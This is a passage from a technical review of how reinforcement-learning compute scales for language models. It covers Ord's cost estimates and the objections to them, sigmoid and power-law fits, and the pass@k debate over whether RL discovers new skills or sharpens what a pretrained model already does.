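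Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel calculates that size can't close the gap. In the standard scaling formula, the loss is a fixed floor plus one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. When model size and data are well balanced, the two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first term, so the second could double without raising the loss. Since the second term roughly halves with each tenfold increase in data, the infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. The formula describes current architectures and training methods, so a new algorithm could do better.

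This comparison is mostly with pretraining, the stage that gets the most bits from each token. So a method can get many bits from each token and still need vastly more data than a person does, which is another reason not to judge RL by bits alone.

People also learn more from each attempt than whether it succeeded. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur whose company fails. The failure itself provides at most one bit of information, but by then the founder has spent years finding out what customers complain about and which hires worked out. An agent could learn this way too if it were trained to predict the results of its actions, as Sutton wants, because every error message and customer reply would then be a prediction target. Ord's figures apply to RL that learns only from the score. They are a much weaker argument against the longer streams of experience that Silver and Sutton have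 in mind, though nobody has yet shown that a language model can learn from such streams as efficiently as a person.

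## How performance grows with RL compute

The leading labs have published few measurements of how much better a model gets with ten times as much RL compute. The most influential are two graphs that OpenAI released with o1. Both show the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer each problem. Ord used these graphs to estimate the returns to RL.

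### Reading the o1 graphs

Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The points in each graph lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of percentage points:

- inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points
- RL: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points

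Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. A 60-point gain takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, so it takes four in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. Using the unrounded RL slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase gives about 4,000 times. In general, matching the gain from a given factor of extra inference takes the square of that factor in RL compute.

OpenAI's graph from the launch of o3 supports the estimate. Scores on another version of the exam rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The rule also predicts that a model with ten times as much RL should need about a third as many tokens for the same score, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. This is roughly how o3 compares with o1. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on tests of software repair and science questions, but this is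 weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received, and Ord infers a tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern.

The newer models probably also had better training data and algorithms. If so, some of the gains attributed to RL compute came from those improvements, and the return to compute alone is even lower than Ord's estimate. However, all the RL curves come from one company and one mathematics exam. Ord argues that other leading labs can't be getting much better returns, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's.

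### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then asks how much RL would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them from a study of programs that play board games, suggest that matching 100 times as much training takes about 1,000 times as much inference. Squaring that gives the figure for RL:

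100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL

Ord calculates that to multiply Grok 4's training compute by a million, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size and then use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

The figure of one million is much less certain than the figure of 10,000, because Ord gets it by combining two rough exponents. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000. If RL and inference were equally effective, it would be 1,000.

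Ord's argument about cost doesn't depend on the figure of a million. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as it reportedly did for Grok 4, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raised the total by only 9% and saved OpenAI from using three times as many tokens per query.

More RL could be worthwhile for a while after spending on it equals spending on pretraining. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on training a model, split equally between the two, and expects to spend $5 billion on serving it. Ten times as much RL would cost another $4.5 billion. Tripling the tokens per query, which by Ord's rule gives the same gain, would cost another $10 billion, so RL is cheaper. But the next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $45 billion, while tripling the tokens would still cost only $10 billion.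 This fits Ord's forecast of another jump or two, though a company with more users could afford to go further.

### Disputes over the slope

Ord first connected these poor returns to the small amount of information in each rollout. In an online discussion of his essay, a commenter objected that a constant handicap wouldn't change the slope, and Ord agreed that the information argument didn't fully explain what he had observed.

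He then tried to work out how much of the slope longer rollouts could explain. R1-Zero's rollouts lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If compute per step grows in the same proportion, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

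That would make RL need twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, but Ord's figure of a million implies three times as many. The commenter guessed that the true ratio was between 1.5 and 2, partly because labs had found it easier to scale up compute than to obtain more training tasks. Models may therefore have overfitted to the tasks they had, and more and better tasks would help. At a ratio of 1.5 to 2, matching the improvement from one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, which would still be expensive, but a lab might eventually manage it.

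Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises the separate objection that Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs without numbered axes. The missing numbers matter little, since Ord found a later version of the o1 graphs that labels the relative amounts of compute. Having so few points is a bigger problem, especially for a conclusion that extrapolates over six orders of magnitude.

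Better algorithms could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a small part of the cost of training. Its main evidence is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which reports a training method with more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI could double the slope in the o1 graph, RL would need 100 times as much compute for a 60-point gain, the same as inference. But Khatri's team used much less compute than OpenAI, so their result shows that the slope can change a great deal, not that it has changed at the leading labs.

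Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, as did the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks it hadn't trained on also rose smoothly. However, Meta published no compute figures, and if rollouts lengthened during training, performance would have risen less steeply with compute than with steps.

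Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the company saw the same log-linear scaling in RL as in pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to mathematics contests. It doesn't refute Ord, who also assumes log-linear scaling, because the dispute is about the slope, and Amodei gave no figures for that.

### More RL or more thinking

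RL improves performance partly by enabling models to benefit from more inference compute. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 3.6, which probably had the same base model. Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better when both used the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

In the discussion of Ord's essay, another commenter objected that RL also raises the level at which more thinking stops helping. A model from before RL might never finish a long software project, even with 100 times as many tokens. For such a task, comparing slopes is misleading because no amount of inference can replace the RL. Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible, and agrees with Ord that it does so largely by letting models produce longer outputs that are still useful. For tasks models can already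 solve by thinking longer, Epoch AI finds that more inference often takes less compute than more RL.

Epoch AI disagrees about how long the extra inference will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

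If a jump in capability takes 1,000 times as much inference, Epoch AI's trend would bring the cost back to its starting point in three to a little over four years. If costs fall threefold a year, as Ord expects, it would take just over six years. Epoch AI concedes that its trend may be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Users who want the newest and hardest tasks done now would also still have to pay the initial price.

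RL can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to solve a problem. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised it for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Ord's rule allows for some saving, since ten times as much RL should cut the tokens needed for a given score to a third. Meta's graphs don't show whether Muse Spark saved more than that.

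### ScaleRL and the ceiling on a training run

A percentage score can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Ord assumes that the o1 graphs show the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues measured a larger part of such a curve, using over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but it used newer chips and trained a much smaller model, with eight billion weights.

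The researchers held back 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set and tested the model on them every 100 steps. They described its pass rate R after an amount of compute C with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. For the longest run, A was 64.5%, B was 1.70 and C_mid was about 10,900 GPU-hours. The table shows what the formula gives for those values.

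| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 74% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable beginning, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. However, the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, so the second half mainly tested whether performance would stay nearly flat. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also followed its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, but it too had made about 90% of its gain before the prediction began.

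The prediction was still useful, because a power law, the curve researchers usually use for pretraining, failed on the same data. Fitted to all 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the team left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times.

With this method and model, no amount of RL would bring the pass rate on these problems to 80%. Other changes did raise the ceiling. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per rollout, instead of 14,000, raised it from 61% to 64.5%. Scout, a larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. Identical runs differed by up to about 1.5 points, so these differences are probably real.

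ScaleRL, the team's best-performing combination of changes, consists of existing techniques. Removing any one of them usually slowed training but hardly lowered the performance ceiling. The team's version of the original GRPO method did worse partly because it became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts ran past the length limit. Some of the steeper slope that Epoch AI cites may therefore come from avoiding this instability, which a well-run lab would do anyway.

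Short tests can also favour the wrong method. Longer rollouts and larger batches both slowed the early part of training but led to higher final scores. A lab that compared methods after only a few thousand GPU-hours might have rejected both.

The S-shaped curve is harder to extrapolate from its slope at any one point. In the longest run, the model needed about five times as much compute (16^(1/B)) to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. Ord's 10,000-fold increase was for going from 20% to 80% on an exam, so the two figures measure different things. But they suggest that RL can be very productive for a short stretch and then nearly stop helping. On a fixed test with a fixed method, returns could eventually be worse than Ord's straight line implies, though a larger base model, a better method or harder tasks would start a new curve.

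The ceiling applies to one set of held-out problems and is not a general limit on ability. Those problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME also rose, but in runs with small batches they stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

### A straight line or a plateau

While a model is still improving, it can be impossible to tell whether its performance is following a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics, and a second copy on mathematics and code. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps, and the two fits were nearly identical. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

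The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. There was only one run of each kind, so the two mixtures may not differ this way in general. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of compute. A good fit to either is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with 100 or 1,000 times as much compute.

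Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning. This matters for the forecasts because labs now want to use RL to improve models at long practical tasks, while most published scaling studies use mathematics problems with short answers.

### Larger models gain more, up to a point

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO. They measured the error rate L, the share of 500 held-back problems that a model got wrong, and found that it fell as a power of the compute C:

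log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

N is the number of weights, and E(N) sets the starting level. The exponent k(N) measures how much a model gains from more RL, and it grows with size but approaches a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

For the base models with up to 32 billion weights, the best fit had a K_max of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion. With those values, ten times as much RL cuts the errors of a 7-billion-weight model by about 10%, those of a 32-billion model by 20%, and those of a 72-billion model by 25%. The reduction for an infinitely large model would be only 30%. The results for the 72-billion model, which the researchers had left out of the fit, were close to the prediction.

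These returns are about as low as Ord's. Raising a score from 20% to 80% means cutting errors by three quarters. By this formula, that would take about 80,000 times as much RL for the 72-billion-parameter model and about 9,000 times as much for an infinitely large one. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiment and should not be taken literally. But they come from different models and a different company's data, so they make it less likely that Ord's low slope was peculiar to OpenAI's graphs. The experiment capped rollouts at 4,096 tokens, which also limited how much the models could gain by thinking longer.

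The limit on k(N) is less certain than the rest, because it depends on how the curve bends between 32 and 72 billion weights, and the team had no larger Qwen2.5 model to test. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights followed the same formula but with a lower limit, at which ten times as much RL would cut errors by 16 to 19%. The formula may therefore be fairly general, although its numbers differ between model families. Tan and colleagues didn't vary how well each model had been pretrained. Shen and colleagues later tried to include this factor in a joint law for pretraining and RL.

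With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. The larger model overtook it only with more compute. The largest model is therefore not always the best choice for a lab with a fixed RL budget.

With total training held constant, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, though repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. The model writes new solutions each time a problem is repeated, so it isn't just training on the same text again. But skills transferred poorly outside mathematics. Results on coding and science barely changed, and some larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Labs may be able to use fewer tasks in each field, but they will probably still need to cover as many fields.

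### Predictable progress in games

The widest test of prediction comes from small game-playing agents, not language models. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents from scratch on two games, the space shooter Starpilot and Craftax, an exploration game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through dungeons. Both games generate new levels for each round, so an agent can't simply memorise them.

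The average game score was a poor measure of progress. A game's designers decide how many points each achievement is worth, so a large improvement in skill can barely change the score. Zheng and colleagues instead held a tournament between all the agents. Each pair played the same levels separately, and the agent with the higher score on a level won it. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess.

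The best rating at each compute budget rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. With ten times as much compute, an agent would therefore beat its predecessor on nearly 80% of levels. After fitting these lines to runs of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the team tested them on larger ones:

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
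| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Predictions extrapolated two orders of magnitude beyond the data were about 80 points too high, or 11 percentage points in win rate. Predictions from average scores were much worse, and already failed badly in Craftax at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Both agents fell short at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which could mean that returns were starting to diminish or that the agents were the wrong size, since the team trained only the size that its own formula recommended for that budget.

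That formula also gives a rule for dividing compute between model size and experience. In both games, the best use of ten times as much compute was to train a model about 2.7 times as large on about 3.7 times as much experience. By following this rule, the team raised the best result on Craftax from 20.6% to 54.0% of the maximum score, although their agent trained on 135 billion frames of experience, compared with 4 billion for the earlier one.

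These agents are tiny compared with language models, and DeepSeek used about 60,000 times as much compute for R1's RL as the largest of these runs. Elo ratings only compare agents with each other, so a steady rise doesn't show whether an agent is close to mastering the game or how useful its improvement would be. The main lesson for RL on language models is that the same training can look erratic or predictable depending on how performance is measured.

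Even in Craftax, progress wasn't always smooth. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, fell behind at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think the game's rules caused this. On most levels the agent has to defeat eight enemies before it can go further down, but on the first level the way down is always open. Agents first learned to fight, which was easier than finding the way down. When they later learned to go straight there, which earned more, they stopped fighting and lost some of that skill. Because they were replacing one skill with another, a larger model had no advantage, while the smaller one could practise more with the same compute.

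The agents' records fit this explanation, since their success at fighting fell as their success at entering the dungeon rose. This pattern resembles a known problem, ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect a scaling law for every RL environment. A designer could build a game with many such switches, and an agent's progress in that game might be impossible to predict from smaller runs.

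Sudden changes on individual tasks can average out, so labs that train language models on thousands of different tasks may be partly protected from them. Cheng and colleagues found that their average scores were steadier than their scores on single tests. But averaging wouldn't help a lab predict whether more RL will produce one particular skill, such as running a long scientific project, especially if training rewards practice at something easier first.

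## What RL adds to a pretrained model

Whether a lab should put extra compute into pretraining or RL depends partly on whether RL can find solutions that the base model could not. If it can, more of the compute should go to RL, and Silver and Sutton's forecast looks stronger. If RL only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and the extra compute should go to pretraining.

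Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test consists of ten software bugs. The base model fixes six of them 20% of the time and three of them 2% of the time, and it never fixes the last one. After RL, the model fixes the six easier bugs 90% of the time. But it has picked up habits that suit those six, and it now fixes the three harder ones only once in 1,000 attempts. Averaged over the ten bugs, the scores are:

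| Attempts per bug (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 54% |
| 8 | 54% | 60% |
| 64 | 82% | 62% |
| 256 | 90% | 67% |

RL has quadrupled pass@1 and lowered pass@256. A user who gets one answer would much prefer the model after RL, but a lab with reliable tests might prefer the base model, because it could run 256 attempts and keep one that passes.

### The base model catches up

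The dispute began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this kind of crossing on every test they tried (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

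A model that guesses often enough will sometimes get the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the RL model did for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

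Yue and colleagues found little difference among the six RL algorithms they tried. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

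These results concern RL as researchers practised it on open models in early 2025. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. They suggested trying better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction.

### Longer training and more attempts

Nvidia's ProRL project was an early reply. It trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than usual and used several measures to keep it exploring. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL as the main evidence on the optimistic side, because the trained model solved puzzles on which the original did poorly.

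In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL with thousands of attempts per question. The second version of the model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it never solved 175 that the starting model did. Chance alone would have made the gains and losses about equal. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%.

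ProRL did improve on its base model for three kinds of puzzle, where its first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts the team tried. In the seven other comparisons Wu and colleagues made, losses exceeded gains, though sometimes only narrowly. After RL, Microsoft's 14-billion-weight Phi-4 model solved 16 questions it hadn't solved before, but failed 23 that it had.

ProRL started with a model that had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its skill through RL. Its test therefore measures what more RL adds to a model that has imitated an RL-trained model. It may underestimate what RL adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

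Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same collection of mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with RL. On the Minerva test, the RL model solved 41% of problems when given one attempt at each, and the SFT model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67% and the RL model 55%. RL reduced the number of problems the model could solve on four of six tests, while SFT did not reduce it on any.

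The narrowing depends at least partly on the training method. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* describes a model trained on puzzles and tested on very hard mathematics. Ordinary RL raised pass@32 by six points but made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or backtrack. Adding a bonus for unusual correct solutions restored those habits and raised pass@32 by another seven points.

### When the base model never succeeds

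A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so the base model could in principle write any solution, and in that strict sense RL can't discover anything. A more useful test of what RL adds is whether the base model would write the solution in a feasible number of attempts.

For long tasks, this makes sharpening hard to distinguish from discovery. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the repair about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises that rate to 99%, the model completes the repair more than a third of the time. Few people would call the improvement in each step a new skill, but the model can now do a repair that it almost always failed before.

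To look for a clear case of discovery, Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote a new programming language and new puzzles for the game, so neither could have been in any model's pretraining data. A model with four billion weights failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

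Pass-or-fail RL alone made no progress because every rollout failed. The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct. After the team switched this model back to pass-or-fail rewards, its pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

This is the best evidence here that RL can take a model from practically never solving a kind of problem to nearly always solving it. It worked only because people designed a reward for partial progress. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models could solve harder versions and some combinations of familiar skills, but mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most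 settings that required a new strategy.

### Old skills in new combinations

Several experiments suggest that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first used next-token prediction to teach a model invented functions that transform strings of text. RL on single functions did not teach the model to apply one function to the output of another, but RL on simple combinations did, and the skill extended to more complex combinations. It also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the basic skills. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

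Yuan and colleagues also argue that the choice of test explains much of the pessimism about RL, because RL can add almost nothing new on tests where the base model already solves most problems given enough attempts.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a related experiment on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training data every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. After RL on the remaining puzzles, the model could also solve the kinds that had been removed. The base model could already write expressions of that form, but it hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them.

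Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They invented an arithmetic with 11 symbols and two kinds of problem: calculating a result, which suits working forwards, and finding the unknown starting value from the result, which suits working backwards. They used SFT to teach one model to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to do either, choosing at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

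The researchers then used RL on longer problems. The forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods passed 95%, mainly because it learned which one suited each problem. None of the runs produced a new method.

The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues call a new combination of old skills a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the ability to chain more steps together an improvement to an old one. In both experiments, the model had learned its basic operations before RL began. Either way, a lab has to teach those operations through pretraining or SFT, and RL can then greatly extend what the model does with them.

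Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much preparation is enough. The task combined two operations on a five-digit string: move the first digit to the end, or add three to the first digit. Each model first learned both operations almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. All then received the same RL. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion weights:

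| Combined examples seen before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| 300 | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

This table could support any position in the dispute. RL does not help without examples. With 100 examples, it raises pass@64 far above its starting level, which looks like discovery. With 300, most of the gain is in pass@1, which looks like sharpening. Qu concludes that we have to specify what the base model can do before we can say what RL adds.

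RL can work even when the pretrained model very rarely succeeds. Another model, with a billion weights, also began at zero on the test problems, but RL raised its pass@1 to 48% on average. Before RL, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, according to the training logs. A pass@k of zero on a test is therefore weak evidence that RL will fail. These are small models on an artificial task, and Qu did not establish that testing the basic skills predicts the outcome of RL better than pass@k alone.

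*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also reports that the benefit of RL depends on what the model learned beforehand. RL kept a model ahead at up to 512 attempts if the model had already learned enough basic skills, but when SFT had taught the combined task directly, the SFT model caught up by 32 attempts.

This gives labs a reason to spend more on the stages before RL, even if they expect most later progress to come from RL. *Front-Loading Reasoning* makes a similar case for putting reasoning examples into pretraining, which raised performance by 19% on average. Later SFT could not fully make up for leaving the examples out, but this result doesn't show whether RL could have.

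### Chess models trained from the beginning

None of these experiments shows how to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL, because each starts with a model that is already pretrained. Shen and colleagues varied both stages in chess models. A chess model needs only 81 tokens, so training one takes little compute, and a program can check every move.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games from the website Lichess. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations, in chess notation without any words, before choosing a move. For RL they used chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights, starting from different points in pretraining, and used 36 of the resulting combinations to fit one formula:

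R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the compute used for RL. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP as a reference amount. A model's score after the reference amount of RL depends on how well it learned to predict human moves. Each tenfold increase in RL compute then adds g points, and g is larger for models that are bigger or were pretrained on more games.

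The fitted curve for f is steep:

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

A model with a loss of 0.52 would solve 19% of the puzzles after the reference amount of RL, and one with a loss of 0.48 would solve 30%. Pretraining on more games also makes later RL more productive. Each tenfold increase in this data adds 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL, while a tenfold increase in model size adds about a point or less.

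Pretraining therefore raises a model's performance before RL and makes it improve faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute to spend on RL grows with the budget, because each further increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less, while a better-pretrained model gains more from RL. In the best results for the 20-million-weight model, RL's share of the FLOPs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

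They then used the formula to search for the best split at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, including for model sizes they had not trained. The best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Quite different splits give almost the same score, but the whole range of good splits moves towards RL as the budget grows.

Under the earlier simple rule, b/(a + b), an RL share of 20% means that a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL. At 28%, it is worth about 2.6 times as much. Ord's figure of a million makes it worth three times as much, which implies an RL share of 25%. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Ord was looking at quite different models. But RL takes less than half of the compute in both cases.

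### Rare good moves and common bad ones

The split also depends on how many attempts the model gets. RL raised pass@1 for models of every size. For all but the smallest, pass@16 hardly changed during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than the same amount of RL did. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. A lab that can check many attempts automatically would therefore want to put more into pretraining than one whose users see a single answer.

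Shen and colleagues took a chess model with 50 million weights and compared the probability it gave every legal move in each position before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model, it would make likely moves more likely and unlikely moves less likely by one uniform rule. The best such rule accounted for only about 17% of the change.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. As puzzles got harder, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured while the correct move stayed out of the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. By the end of RL, the right move was the most likely, but a different wrong move still had substantial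 probability. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others can leave pass@16 flat even when the model's play has changed a great deal.

RL probably reinforces wrong moves because, when every rollout on a puzzle fails, nothing in the training on that puzzle corrects a bad habit the model has picked up from other puzzles.

The correct moves whose probability RL raised from below 5% are weaker evidence of discovery than they seem. A model that gives a move a 4% probability has a 48% chance of trying it at least once in 16 attempts. At 1%, it has a 92% chance of trying it in 256 attempts. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already find many of these moves before RL. The study does, however, rule out the idea that RL makes the same adjustment everywhere.

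RL also led the models to consider more candidate moves and choose better among them, but they didn't look further ahead. If this holds for language models, more RL of the same kind may help less with long projects than with short problems.

### Does the chess law apply to large language models?

Shen and colleagues tested part of the law on text. They pretrained a language model with about a billion weights, mostly on mathematical writing, and saved 14 versions trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions pretrained on more text improved faster. They used only one model size, however, and did not estimate the best RL share for text.

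Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds evidence from a larger model. Before training Composer 2, Cursor tested how further pretraining on code affects RL, using a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. It trained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of compute, then gave each the same short SFT and the same RL. Versions with lower loss on Cursor's own code earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps. The comparison covered only three versions, and Cursor did not repeat it on Composer 2 itself, which has about a trillion weights. But Cursor had a practical reason to run the test, because it needed to decide whether further pretraining was worth paying for.

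Composer 2 is also a counterexample to flat pass@k. During RL, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose on programming tasks it had not trained on. Cursor concludes that RL was increasing the range of problems the model could solve. A crossing could still appear at much larger numbers of attempts, as in ProRL, where it appeared only after hundreds. Still, agents that edit large codebases are closer to what labs now train than the mathematics models of early 2025 are, and RL has more opportunity to turn a tiny chance of success into a useful one when a task has hundreds of steps.

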